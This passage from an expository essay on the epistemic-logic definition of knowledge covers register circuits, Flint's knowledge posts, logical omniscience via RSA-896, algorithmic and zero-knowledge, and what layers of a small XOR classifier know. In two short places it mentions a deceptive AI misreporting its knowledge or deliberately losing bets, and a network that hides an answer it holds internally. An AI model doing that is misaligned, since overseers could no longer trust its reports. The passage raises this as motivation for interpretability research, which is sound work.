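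The register still knows that somebody has shown a red card, because the value [1, 19] occurs only after that as long as the reader works. The circuit is the same as before, but the register now knows only a fact about the reader, not one about Fred. The combining rule also makes the mistake permanent. An honest blue card shown later can't correct it, because being at least 14 is compatible with being at least 19.

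If the country raises the voting age to 21, the register still knows Fred's age, but an output of 1 no longer guarantees that he can vote. No sensor reading will reveal the change, and the only remedy is for a person to replace the 18 in the circuit with 21.

Storing sentences would not have helped, since a stored rule about the voting age goes out of date in the same way. A real robot, SRI's Flakey, had similar trouble. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* describes a control system for Flakey that left its plans partly unfinished to avoid overly strong expectations about the environment. In *Moving Walls*, Schoppers (2008) recalls Flakey expecting a doorway where there was none and taking the wall for an obstacle that could move. Schoppers's program worked well only where it used sensor feedback. Elsewhere, expectations built into its procedures overrode what Flakey was sensing.

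The way one part of a robot behaves can also give knowledge to another part. Rosenschein and Kaelbling observe that a state carries more information when the designer constrains the rest of the system more tightly, including the part that chooses actions. If the steering circuit never takes the robot into the kitchen, then every register knows that the robot is not in the kitchen. If the designer replaces that circuit with one that could take the robot there, every register loses this knowledge.

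Because real sensors are sometimes wrong, a designer might require only that a value make a fact very probable. Rosenschein and a visiting student, Michal Irani, worked on such a version and met a difficulty that K doesn't have. Under K, a second register can't undo a fact that the first establishes, but it can make a probable fact improbable. A red card makes it likely that Fred is an adult, but a height sensor that reads 120 centimetres makes it unlikely. The designer can then no longer build the parts separately and combine what they establish. To get around this, they had the designer state bounds on the probability of a proposition given only part of the machine's state, and a prototype tool used these bounds to derive circuits.

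### Rocks, cameras and go-karts

So far, the designer has decided in advance which facts matter. Without a designer, a great deal counts as knowledge under K. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Flint (2021) began a series of posts trying to define, in purely physical terms, when a region of the world is accumulating knowledge. Flint wanted a test that would work on the products of machine learning, which have no blueprints. An object engraved with instructions for building advanced technology should pass the test. A plain rock should fail it, and so should a video camera that has drifted through space since the universe began, filming whatever was in front of it.

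One candidate test was mutual information, which measures how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. The rock passes easily, because light that has bounced off people and buildings leaves traces in its electrons. K is stricter because it requires a fact to be true at every matching point, while mutual information requires only a statistical connection. But if the rock's exact arrangement of electrons occurs at only one point in the system, then under K the rock still knows the whole state of the world, as the thermometer did when it showed "hot".

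In a comment on the post, a reader who signs as duck_master accepted that the rock knows about human affairs when it is described down to its particles, but not when it is described as an ordinary lump, because the coarser description leaves out the traces. This makes the choice of local state explicit. Flint replied that if a robot vacuum cleaner has unexpectedly acquired a sophisticated understanding of human psychology, its owner may want to switch it off. The owner has less reason to be alarmed if it has only recorded some videos of people, even if someone could in principle work out the same psychology from the videos. On Flint's view, knowledge requires information in a form that is ready to guide action, so information alone isn't sufficient.

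The obvious repair is to judge the machine by what it does. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) describes a test that suddenly moves a machine into a different environment and compares its performance there with how it would have done had it been there from the start. A go-kart that has seen a right-hand bend ahead and planned for it does badly if the bend suddenly turns left. A go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall performs the same either way. If this second kart is fitted with sensors and a hard drive that records everything, it has more information about the track than the first kart but still drives as before. By this test, the first kart has knowledge and the second does not, with or without the recording equipment.

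Flint then found a counterexample to this test. A ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coastline, and the ship sinks before anyone uses it. No action ever depended on the map, but there still seems to have been knowledge on board.

K has trouble with the same two cases because what a system knows under K depends on what its local state includes. If the recording kart's local state includes the hard drive, the kart knows which way the bend goes. The analyst can avoid this result by counting only the parts that control the steering, which are in the same state before a left bend as before a right one. But an analyst who excludes everything that never affects what a system does must also exclude the ship's map. The definition does not specify which parts to include.

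### The designer's answer

Computer scientists who use K can reply that they offered it as a tool for designers, not as a theory of minds. On that view, a knowing rock is odd but harmless. Rosenschein and Kaelbling's treatment of goals shows how little psychology they had in mind. They pick one overall goal for the machine and say that a register has the goal p if it carries the information that p would bring about the overall goal. An impossible condition implies anything, so by this definition every register always has any impossible condition as a goal. They note this and accept it, because a designer is interested only in the other goals.

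The tool is good at showing what a machine cannot do, as it was with the two generals. Another reader of Flint, johnswentworth, gives the example of a medieval smith who can't tell apart two kinds of iron that need different treatment, so he has to treat them alike. If somebody hands him a paper marked with one symbol for the first kind and a different symbol for the second, he can treat them differently.

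But the paper helps the smith only if he can read it. Under K, he knows which iron he has as soon as he holds the symbols, because a correct rule from symbols to kinds of iron exists, whether or not he has that rule. So anyone who gives this reply can no longer claim that K separates information a machine can use from information it merely contains. Flint wanted that distinction, and so does the owner of the vacuum cleaner.

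Rosenschein and Kaelbling's method supplied what K left out. They require that a value in a machine stand for a condition that means something to the designer, and that the machine work in such a way that the condition holds whenever the value occurs. K expresses only the second requirement. The designer meets the first by deciding, before there is any circuit, that the number in the register will be Fred's age, and then connecting the register to the part that needs the age. The register is usable because the designer has already settled what its number stands for.

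Rosenschein and Kaelbling were more interested in designing new machines, but they recognised that their theory can also be used to work out what an existing machine's states encode, given a description of its environment. Finding out what a trained network knows requires starting from the existing machine, since training produces the circuit without the labels. Flint hoped to do this by looking directly at a system's internals, because a deceptive AI might misreport what it knows or deliberately lose bets about it, and allowed that this may be impossible. K depends only on internal states and possible runs, so lying doesn't change what a machine knows under the definition. However, Rosenschein and Kaelbling remark that the total information in a state is too abstract to be useful until someone expresses limited parts of it in understandable terms. The designer's rules supply those terms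 for a compiled register, but someone has to find them for a trained network, whose state gives it the same knowledge whether or not anyone does.

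## A computer that holds a number it cannot factor

The circuit that checks whether Fred can vote only has to compare two numbers. Under K, it would know the same things even if the comparison took a thousand years, because the definition doesn't mention time or effort. This omission hardly matters for a thermometer or a robot at a door, but it matters a great deal for a computer that stores a long number nobody can factor.

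### 3233 and RSA-896

Suppose a process stores 3233, the product of two primes, and has not yet done anything with the number. At every point where the process is in this state, the stored number is 3233. The only pair of primes with that product is 53 and 61, so the smaller prime factor of the stored number is 53 at all of these points, and the process therefore knows that it is 53. Calculating the factor would also be easy, since a program that tries the primes in order reaches 53 at the sixteenth division.

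Now let the stored number be RSA-896, which has 270 decimal digits, or 896 bits. It is one of the products of secret primes that RSA Security began publishing as a challenge in 1991, according to Scientific American, and it joined the list in 2001. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its two prime factors, each 135 digits long, which Weis found with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September 2026. Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), as *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes, and the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. The GPUs were idle, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

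The argument about 3233 doesn't depend on the number's length, so it also works for RSA-896. Any computer that had RSA-896 in its memory in 2001 knew both factors under K. The 2026 calculation gave Weis's machines new knowledge, such as that the calculation had finished, but none about the factors.

None of the analyst's three choices can fix this. Adding runs doesn't help, because 3233 has the same factors in every possible run. An interpretation that made "53 divides the stored number" true at one point and false at another, with 3233 in memory at both, would be wrong. The analyst could leave the number out of the local state, but then the process would not know the number's last digit either, which it can obviously read.

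### Logical omniscience

The factors are one example of what Hintikka called logical omniscience. A process knows everything that follows from what it knows, even if the derivation takes more steps than any computer could carry out. This holds whatever rule the analyst uses to decide which points count as possible. The textbook by Fagin and colleagues discusses models with "impossible worlds", in which logic can fail, but there the analyst has to decide which of these worlds count as possible for the process.

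Assuming omniscience is sometimes useful. It strengthened the result about the two generals, since even generals with unlimited time to think could not attack. It can also strengthen a guarantee of secrecy. *Knowledge and Security* (Pucella, 2013) describes a puzzle in which Alice and Betty each draw three cards from a pack of seven and Eve gets the last one. Alice and Betty must tell each other their hands aloud, with Eve listening, without Eve learning who holds any of the other cards.

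Suppose Alice has 1, 2 and 3, Betty has 4, 5 and 6, and Eve has 7. Alice announces that her hand is one of these seven: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356. Betty can rule out every hand that contains one of her own cards, which leaves only 123. She then announces that Eve has 7, so Alice can work out Betty's hand. Eve can rule out the three hands that contain 7. Of the four that remain (123, 145, 246 and 356), each of the other six cards is in exactly two, so for each of those cards Eve's state is compatible with Alice having it and with Alice not having it. Eve therefore does not know, under K, who holds any of them, and a faster computer would not help her.

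Most encryption in use is different. In the RSA system, a receiver publishes a modulus and an exponent, say 3233 and 17. To send the message 65, the sender divides 65¹⁷ by 3233 and sends the remainder, 2790. Someone who has the factors 53 and 61 can calculate another exponent, 413, that turns 2790 back into 65. An eavesdropper sees 3233, 17 and 2790. Only one message below 3233 encrypts to 2790, so the message is 65 at every point compatible with her state, and she knows it under K. The same holds when the modulus has hundreds of digits, so no RSA message would be secret if secrecy meant that the eavesdropper does not know the message under K.

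### Awareness and algorithmic knowledge

Computer scientists who use K have proposed several repairs. In the one that Fagin and Halpern published in 1988, the analyst attaches to each state a list of the formulas that the process is *aware* of. The process explicitly knows φ if it knows φ under K and φ is on the list:

Xᵢφ = Kᵢφ ∧ Aᵢφ

Here Aᵢφ means that φ is on process i's list. Explicit knowledge is no longer closed under implication, since a process can be aware of some formulas but not of what follows from them. For the computer that stores RSA-896, the analyst leaves the formula stating the number's factors off the list until the calculation is over. This gives the right answer about whether the computer knows the factors, but only because the analyst already had that answer when drawing up the list.

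Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994) define *algorithmic knowledge*, which also has its own chapter in the textbook, by giving each process an algorithm. The algorithm takes a formula φ and the process's local state and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The process algorithmically knows φ if the answer is "Yes". The definition allows the algorithm to return "Yes" even when φ is false. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, call an algorithm *sound* if it returns "Yes" only when the process knows φ under K and "No" only when it does not. With a sound algorithm, algorithmic knowledge is a special case of awareness, in which the process is aware of the formulas for which the algorithm returns "Yes".

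Suppose the algorithm does a single division when asked whether some number divides the stored one. When asked for the smaller prime factor, it tries the primes in order and gives up after a million divisions.

| Proposition | 3233 stored | RSA-896 stored |
|---|---|---|
| The stored number is odd | Yes | Yes |
| Its smaller prime factor is below 100 | Yes | No |
| Its smaller prime factor is below 10¹³⁴ | Yes | ? |
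| Weis's smaller factor divides it | No | Yes |

Under K, both processes know whether each of the four propositions is true. Under algorithmic knowledge they differ in the third row, as they should. The last row is more awkward, because the process algorithmically knew in 2001 that Weis's 135-digit factor divides RSA-896. With RSA-896 in memory, it needed only a single division to confirm this, but nobody could have asked the question, because the question contains the factor.

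So it matters what kind of question the algorithm can answer. An algorithm that can always answer "is the smaller prime factor below m?" can also find the factor, because each answer can halve the remaining range. The smaller factor of RSA-896 is below 2⁴⁴⁸, so 448 answers are enough. An algorithm that can only check a proposed divisor also answers correctly every time, but its answers don't halve the range.

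Algorithmic knowledge has worked best in the analysis of security protocols. Analysts there commonly assume an attacker who can intercept every message and decrypt anything she has the key for, but who can never break the encryption. Pucella compares an encrypted message to a locked box, which the attacker can hold without being able to open. Suppose she has intercepted message m encrypted with key k, and k encrypted with another key j. Under K she knows that m is among the things she holds, since this depends only on what she has intercepted. Her algorithm decrypts whatever it has keys for and looks for m. Without j it returns "?". If she gets j, it decrypts k, uses k to decrypt m, and returns "Yes". Halpern and Pucella proved that this algorithm finds exactly the messages that the assumed attacker can extract, and that when it returns "Yes" she does hold the message. The same framework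 covers an attacker who cannot factor large numbers.

### Algorithms that use chance

Many useful algorithms make random choices and are sometimes wrong. Halpern and Pucella's example is Rabin's test for whether a number n is prime. The algorithm picks a random number a below n and does a quick calculation with a and n. If n is prime, the result is 0 for every a. If n is composite (not prime), the result is 1 for at least half of the possible choices of a. The algorithm returns "Yes" for 0 and "No" for 1, so only a "Yes" can be wrong. If the computer that stores RSA-896 runs the test repeatedly, it will soon get a "No" and can then be certain that the number is composite, without having factored it.

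The answer varies from one attempt to the next, so it isn't obvious whether the process algorithmically knows that n is prime. Halpern and Pucella solve this by treating the sequence of coin tosses as an additional input. The sequence determines the answer, and the analyst can state the probability that the algorithm returns "Yes".

Halpern and Pucella then ask how strongly a "Yes" from an imperfect algorithm supports the hypothesis that n is prime. Even if the test passes at most half of the composites, a number that passes may still be unlikely to be prime, because primes are rare. About one in 310 numbers of 448 bits is prime. If the test passed half of the composites, about 155 of them would pass for every prime, and a single "Yes" would leave the chance that n is prime below one per cent. Twenty "Yes" answers in a row would raise it above 99.9 per cent. Halpern and Pucella therefore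 treat the answer as evidence and give it a weight for each hypothesis, which is the probability of the answer under that hypothesis divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the hypotheses. One "Yes" has a weight of at least 1/(1 + ½) = ⅔ for "prime". Converting this weight into a probability also requires knowing how common primes are among the numbers being tested.

They also let the attacker from the previous section guess keys. If there are N possible keys, the intercepted messages use n of them (fewer than half), and the attacker makes r random guesses, her probability of obtaining a given message is below 1 − e^(−2rn/N), unless she was certain to obtain it anyway. With 128-bit keys, one key in use and 10¹⁸ guesses, this bound is less than one in 10²⁰.

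### A limit on resources

The analyst can set a limit on computation instead of naming an algorithm, and ask whether any algorithm within that limit would suffice. Yoram Moses proposed this in 1988 in *Resource-bounded knowledge*, with polynomial time as the main example. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A process would then know φ in this sense if some polynomial-time algorithm can establish φ from the process's local state.

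This limit excludes nothing for a single number. A very short program can print the two factors that Weis found. It runs almost instantly, and as a mathematical object it existed in 2001, though nobody could have written it then. If the test is whether some fast algorithm exists, every process knew the factors of RSA-896 all along, just as under K. The limit excludes something only if one algorithm has to work for a whole family of numbers of increasing length. No publicly known polynomial-time algorithm for ordinary computers factors all numbers, but nobody has proved that none exists. So an analyst who uses this definition cannot say for certain that a process storing a long modulus does not know its factors.

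The two definitions differ in whether the process must have an algorithm or the algorithm need only exist. An analyst who requires the process to have one must be able to say which algorithm it is.

### What a zero-knowledge proof withholds

A zero-knowledge proof is a conversation in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson then showed, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, that if secure encryption is possible, such proofs exist for every statement in NP, the class of statements with short proofs that are easy to check.

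An early type of zero-knowledge proof can use the modulus 3233. The prover wants to show that 301 has a square root modulo 3233, meaning a number whose square leaves the remainder 301 when divided by 3233. She has such a number, 100, and doesn't want to reveal it. She picks a random number, say 1000, and sends the remainder of its square, 1003. The verifier tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks for the random number, receives 1000, and checks that its square leaves 1003. If it lands tails, he asks for the remainder of the product of her two numbers, receives 3010, and checks that 3010² leaves the same remainder as 1003 × 301.

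If 301 had no square root, a prover could not have correct answers to both questions, because dividing one answer by the other (in the arithmetic of remainders) would give a square root of 301. A cheating prover therefore passes each round at most half the time, and passes twenty rounds in a row less than once in a million attempts.

The verifier could have written the record of this conversation alone. He would toss the coin first and, if it landed tails, pick 3010 at random and calculate the first message that fits it, 1003. The real conversation convinces him only because the prover had to send 1003 before she knew the question. *Zero knowledge* means that this kind of forgery is always possible. *A logic of interactive proofs* (2021) defines a protocol as perfectly zero-knowledge if a randomised program can produce records that nobody can tell from real ones.

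Under K, the verifier knows whether 301 has a square root modulo 3233 before the conversation starts, because the answer depends only on two numbers he holds. He also knows all four roots, 100, 1425, 1808 and 3133, but not which of them the prover is using. If a careless prover simply sends 100, then under K he learns only which root she had. With a modulus of hundreds of digits, though, she would have given him something he had no practical way of finding. It could even help him factor the modulus, since someone with both 100 and 1425 can take the difference, 1325, which is 25 × 53, and so find the factor 53. K treats the careful and the careless prover almost alike, so it cannot be used to state the guarantee.

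Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, therefore used *practical knowledge*, a notion that takes the verifier's limited computing power into account. They proved that in a zero-knowledge proof the prover leaks no practical knowledge of any fact except the one she is proving. They needed a separate theorem to show that she leaks no knowledge of how to compute anything, such as the factors of a number. This is because the verifier may be able to confirm every true statement about a factor that someone puts to him and still be unable to produce the factor.

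*An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* (Halpern, Pass and Raman, 2009) gives a formula about knowledge that expresses zero knowledge exactly, which earlier work had left as an open problem. The formula is based on a property called relation hiding. Roughly, if the verifier can produce a number after the conversation that stands in some relation to the input, he could have produced one before it. The formula is about what the verifier can generate, and the analyst still has to specify which computations the verifier can do.

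### Saying which algorithm the machine has

Alechina and Logan argue in their workshop paper *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents* that interpreted systems model agents with limited resources poorly. To find out what an agent knows, the analyst must examine every global state in which the agent has the same local state, although the answer was supposed to depend on the agent alone. Beyond what the agent really knows, K credits it with every tautology, every consequence of what it knows, and facts about the whole system. If only one global state is compatible with the agent's current local state, and that state has only one successor, the agent "knows" everything that will be true next.

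This last complaint is like the case of the thermometer that knew the time when it showed "hot", and an analyst can often deal with it by adding runs. The complaint about consequences is harder to answer, because 3233 has the same factors in every run, whichever runs the analyst includes.

Alechina and Logan also object that algorithmic knowledge treats the algorithm as if it ran instantly. If Weis's program counts as the algorithm of the machines that ran it, they algorithmically knew the factors as soon as the program and RSA-896 were both in memory, ten days before the program found them. The analyst can avoid this result by building a time limit into the algorithm, as with the limit of a million divisions.

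Their own proposal is that the analyst write down a fixed translation from memory contents to statements. If the location for a temperature sensor contains 20, the agent believes that it is 20 degrees outside, whether or not it is. An agent with two sensors may hold contradictory beliefs. A process with 3233 in memory would believe that the number is 3233, but it would have no beliefs about the factor 53 until a program stored 53 in a location that the translation covers. This avoids omniscience, but only because someone who understands the machine has supplied the translation, much as Rosenschein and Kaelbling's designer decided that a register would stand for Fred's age.

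An analyst can read a communication protocol's algorithm in its program, but she has to guess an attacker's algorithm, and the guess can go out of date. An analyst who assumed in August 2026 that no attacker could factor an 896-bit modulus would have been wrong by the end of September, although the GPUs and the software that Claude adapted were already available. The definition leaves unclear whether a computer with idle GPUs and a model that can write programs "has" every algorithm that the model could write for it. It remains reasonable to assume that no attacker can factor longer numbers. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring site, still listed RSA-2048 as unbroken on 1 December 2026 and estimated that it is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. In the 2013 survey, Pucella concluded that further progress in applying epistemic logic to security would need a deeper understanding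 of resource-bounded knowledge.

A trained network comes with one algorithm, the fixed calculation that turns its input into its output. If the analyst takes this as the knowledge algorithm, and counts the network as knowing φ when it outputs "Yes" to the question whether φ, then the network's algorithmic knowledge depends only on what it outputs. A network that holds the answer internally but outputs something else would count as not knowing it, and this is the case that ELK researchers worry about.

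The analyst could instead add an algorithm that reads the network's internal state, such as a probe, a small model trained to read off one property. But the network may not contain anything like that algorithm. An added algorithm that is too weak misses things that the network uses, and one that is strong enough recovers everything that K counted as knowledge. For example, an algorithm that could factor large numbers would find the factors of RSA-896 from the internal state of any network that had merely copied the number there.

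## A small trained classifier

A trained network's fixed calculation is easiest to follow when there are only four possible inputs. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Its output should be their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. A unit in a network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually adds a constant. Training sets the weights: a program adjusts them step by step until the outputs match the labels on a collection of examples. A single sum followed by a cutoff cannot compute exclusive-or, so this network has a *hidden layer* of two units between the inputs and the output:

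h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training rarely produces weights this simple, but simple weights keep the arithmetic short.

### What each layer knows

Suppose the system has four runs, one for each input, and the local state of a layer is the list of its current values.

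| Input (x₁, x₂) | Hidden layer (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The input layer is in a different state for each pair of input values, so it knows both values. The hidden layer has the same state for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so at those points it doesn't know which of the two inputs is 1. The output is 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0).

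The hidden layer therefore knows whether both inputs are 1, because the state (2, 1) occurs only then. The output does not always know this. When it is 1, it knows that the inputs are not both 1, but when it is 0, the inputs could be both 1 or both 0. A proposition about the inputs can be true or false on each of the four input pairs, which makes 16 possible patterns. The input layer always knows whether the proposition is true for all 16 patterns, the hidden layer for eight, and the output for four: "always true", "always false", exclusive-or and its opposite.

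This loss is general. In a feedforward network, each layer calculates its values from the layer before it and from nothing else. Suppose a layer knows φ on some input. Take any other input that puts the previous layer in the same state. It must put this layer in the same state too, so φ is true there as well. The previous layer therefore also knows φ. Going forward through the network, a layer can merge inputs that the previous layer kept apart, but it can never separate inputs that the previous layer merged. (Many modern networks let some values bypass a layer. The argument still works for them if the analyst counts the bypassing values as part of the state.)

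So training doesn't give this network any knowledge that its input lacked, which is odd if one thinks of training as the way a network comes to know things. Under K, a single unit that calculates x₁ + 2x₂ even knows more than the trained output. It gives 0, 2, 1 and 3 for the four inputs, so it knows both x₁ and x₂, and it knows whether exactly one is 1 because the rule "yes for 1 and 2, no for 0 and 3" exists. Few people would say that this unit has solved exclusive-or. The hidden layer puts the answer into a form that one weighted sum and a cutoff can extract, and an analyst needs something like algorithmic knowledge to credit it for that.

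The analyst also has to decide what counts as the output's state. If the trained network's output were 0.998 for (0, 1) and 1.001 for (1, 0), one could tell from the exact number which input is 1. In practice people use only the decision, which here is 1 if the number is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. From here on, "the output" means the decision.

### A lamp over a staircase

These propositions were all about the network's own inputs, but people train classifiers to find out about something else. Suppose a staircase has a lamp with one switch at the top and one at the bottom, wired so that the lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up. The inputs are the switch positions, with 1 for up, and the output 1 now stands for "the lamp is lit".

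The weights do not determine this meaning, since the same network could just as well be used to detect whether two judges disagree. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) point out that without a principled way of reading logical statements into neural networks, every network represents every possible piece of logical knowledge. They want the reading to fit the network's data, but add that the field lacks general conditions that would ensure this.

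K avoids part of the problem, because the analyst has to say at which points the lamp is lit but not which output stands for it. The meaning of the output matters only when someone acts on it. If somebody swaps the outputs, so that the network gives 0 whenever the lamp is lit and 1 whenever it is dark, the network is wrong every time but still knows at every point whether the lamp is lit.

What the output knows also depends on whether the bulb works in every run of the system. If it does, the output knows at every point whether the lamp is lit.

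### Why a safe action requires knowledge

Suppose a delivery robot may use the stairs only when the lamp is lit, because its camera needs the light. The robot sets off when the network's output is 1. The knowledge of preconditions principle, which explained why the sender of a bit must wait for an acknowledgement, applies to the robot too. Moses (2016) proves it in a general form in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*: if φ is a necessary condition for an action, then so is knowing φ.

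φ is a *necessary condition* for an action in a system if φ is true at every point where the agent performs the action. An action is *conscious*, in a sense unrelated to awareness, if the agent's local state determines whether the agent performs it. To prove the theorem, suppose the agent performs such an action at point x, and let y be any point where it has the same local state. Since the action is conscious, the agent performs it at y too. Since φ is a necessary condition for the action, φ is true at y. φ is therefore true at every point with that local state, which means that the agent knows φ at x.

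Moses's example is a cash machine that may pay only customers with good credit. Alice has plenty of money, but the machine can't reach the bank's computers, so it must turn her away. The bank's rule is about Alice's account and doesn't mention what the machine knows, but the machine can't pay her under that rule without knowing that her credit is good. Moses's lecture slides, *Knowledge and Distributed Coordination* (2019), give the same analysis for an autonomous car that may enter an intersection only when there is no cross-traffic.

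The theorem can fail for an agent that acts at random. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions. "It is performing the first action" is true whenever the agent performs that action, so it is trivially a necessary condition for the action. But the agent's state before the toss is compatible with either action, so the agent doesn't know which one it is performing. The same is true of a network that draws its answer at random from several candidates, unless the analyst includes the random draw in the network's local state.

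An ordinary classifier has no such random step. Giving a label is an action, and the classifier's state determines which label it gives. If it gives the label "lit" only when the lamp is lit, in every run of the system, then whenever it gives that label, it knows that the lamp is lit. The same goes for "not lit". So a classifier that never errs on the assumed runs knows whether the lamp is lit, and by the argument about layers, so does every earlier layer. This conclusion requires the classifier to be correct on every run the analyst has included, even those on which no one has tested it.

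### One dead bulb in a thousand

Suppose the system has a thousand equally likely runs in which exactly one switch is up, and the bulb is dead in one of them. The output is 1 in all thousand. Since the lamp is dark in one, the output does not know that the lamp is lit in any of them, including the 999 in which it is. The probability that the lamp is lit, given that the output is 1, is 99.9 per cent. (When the output is 0, it still knows that the lamp is dark.)

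No layer of the network can do better, because the positions of the switches are the same whether or not the bulb works. Other errors arise inside the network and leave the earlier layers' knowledge intact. Suppose all the bulbs work but the sensors on the switches are imprecise, so that "down" reads as anything from 0 to 0.3 and "up" as anything from 0.7 to 1. If both switches are down and both read 0.3, the network calculates 0.6, which is above the cutoff, so its decision is wrong. But the calculated number is never above 0.6 when the switches match and never below 0.7 when they differ, so it counts as knowledge of whether the lamp is lit, even though the decision doesn't. Moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.65 would fix the error without changing any weights. Moses remarks that a designer has to make sure both that an agent gets the knowledge it needs and that it detects that it has it, and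 with the cutoff at 0.5 this network meets only the first requirement.

For an engineer, K is too strict about the dead bulb. Under K, neither a classifier that is right 999 times in a thousand nor one that guesses counts as knowing, and any real classifier will make some mistakes if the system includes enough runs. There are two well-known ways to relax the definition.

### Knowledge with a probability

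Fagin and Halpern's *Reasoning about knowledge and probability* (1994) added formulas about probability to epistemic logic. Pacuit and Sack's *Reasoning with Probabilities* presents a version of Fagin and Halpern's language in which a formula can compare a weighted sum of an agent's probabilities with a number. Such a formula can state that φ is at least 99.9 per cent probable for an agent, or at least twice as probable as ψ.

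The analyst has to say where the probabilities come from, and usually starts with a probability for each run and then takes the probability of φ given the agent's local state. K required only a list of runs, but this version also requires the frequency of each one. If nobody knows how often bulbs fail, the figure of 99.9 per cent has no basis. In *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, Halpern and Tuttle (1993) treat choices that are not governed by chance as made by an adversary. The analyst fixes these choices and calculates probabilities only for what is left. If an adversary decides whether the bulb is dead, there are two separate systems. When the output is 1, the lamp is certainly lit in one and certainly dark in the other, and there is no overall probability that it is lit.

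High probability also lacks some of the useful properties of K. A statement that is 99.9 per cent probable can be false, and many such statements can be improbable together. If a classifier labels a thousand staircases with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting each one right, and its errors are independent, the chance that all the labels are correct is only about 37 per cent. Under K, an agent that knows each label is correct also knows that all of them are.

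The task specification might still allow the robot to use the stairs if the lamp is lit in at least, say, 95 per cent of the cases in which the robot sets off. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, Zamir and Moses (2020) asked what an agent has to believe when its task is specified this way. They define an agent's *degree of belief* in φ as the probability of φ given the agent's local state.

In their main example, Alice and Bob should fire at the same moment, and each message between them gets lost with probability 0.1. When Alice has orders to fire, she sends Bob two messages. If at least one arrives, Bob replies "Yes" and fires in the next round. Otherwise he replies "No" and does not fire. Alice fires in that round whatever she hears. When Alice fires, Bob must fire too with probability at least 0.95. The protocol achieves 0.99, because both of Alice's messages get lost with probability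 0.01.

| What Alice receives | How often | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

In nine cases out of a thousand, Alice fires although she is certain that Bob won't. An agent can therefore meet a requirement about probability while sometimes acting against its own information. The knowledge of preconditions principle rules this out for strict requirements. The average of the beliefs in the table, weighted by how often they occur, is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which is also the probability of success. Zamir and Moses prove that the two are equal whenever, given the agent's state, whether φ holds is independent of whether the agent acts. The agent's states divide up all the cases in which it acts, so its overall success rate is the weighted average of its success rates in each state, and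 those are its degrees of belief. The independence condition holds whenever the state determines the action, as it does in an ordinary classifier.

The staircase example shows what the theorem implies for layers. Suppose the bulb and the bottom switch always work, but the top switch has a worn contact, so the lamp stays dark in one in 500 of the runs where only the top switch is up. Suppose also that each switch is equally likely to be the one that is up. When only the bottom switch is up, the input layer knows that the lamp is lit. When only the top switch is up, the probability that the lamp is lit is 99.8 per cent. The hidden layer merges the two cases, so at the hidden layer and the output the probability is the average, 99.9 per cent, in both. A robot that read the input layer directly could refuse to move when only the top switch is up, and would then never use dark stairs. Alice can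 improve in the same way by not firing after a "No", which raises the probability that Bob fires when she does from 0.99 to about 0.999.

An agent's average belief can meet a requirement even if its belief rarely does in individual runs. In one of Zamir and Moses's constructions, an agent that always acts can satisfy a 95 per cent requirement although its belief is just under 95 per cent in 99 runs out of a hundred, because it is certain in the remaining one. But its belief cannot often be far below the requirement. If an agent succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε², then with probability at least 1 − ε its degree of belief when it acts is at least 1 − ε. Otherwise its belief would fall short of certainty by more than ε in more than a fraction ε of the cases, and the average shortfall would be more than ε². For a label that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, ε is about 0.032, so the state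 of any layer makes the label at least 96.8 per cent probable in at least 96.8 per cent of the cases in which the network gives it. Zamir and Moses call this *probably approximately knowing*. It is the nearest thing to the knowledge of preconditions principle that an imperfect classifier satisfies.

### Knowledge under an assumption

The other repair needs no probabilities. *Belief as Defeasible Knowledge* (Moses and Shoham, 1993) reverses the traditional idea that knowledge is a kind of belief by defining belief as knowledge relative to an assumption. In the simplest form, an agent believes φ relative to an assumption α if it knows that α implies φ, written K(α → φ).

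Let α be "the bulb works". At every point where the output is 1, either the lamp is lit or the bulb is dead, so the output knows that if the bulb works, the lamp is lit. Relative to α, it believes that the lamp is lit in all thousand runs, and in one of them the belief is false. One bad run no longer spoils the other 999. (This simple form has a flaw. An agent that knows α to be false believes everything relative to α, because a false statement implies anything. The analyst can avoid this by also requiring that the agent does not know that α is false.)

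A poorly chosen assumption makes the definition empty. If α is "the network's label is correct", then every classifier believes its own labels, even one that always gives the label "lit". "The bulb works" is a better assumption because it doesn't mention the network and somebody can check it with a light meter. The robot at the club door knew Fred's age only relative to assumptions of this kind, about Fred and his cards. For a network that classifies photographs, people tend to assume something vaguer, such as "the photograph resembles those in the training set". Nobody has a precise version that guarantees a correct label.

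### Which runs a trained network has

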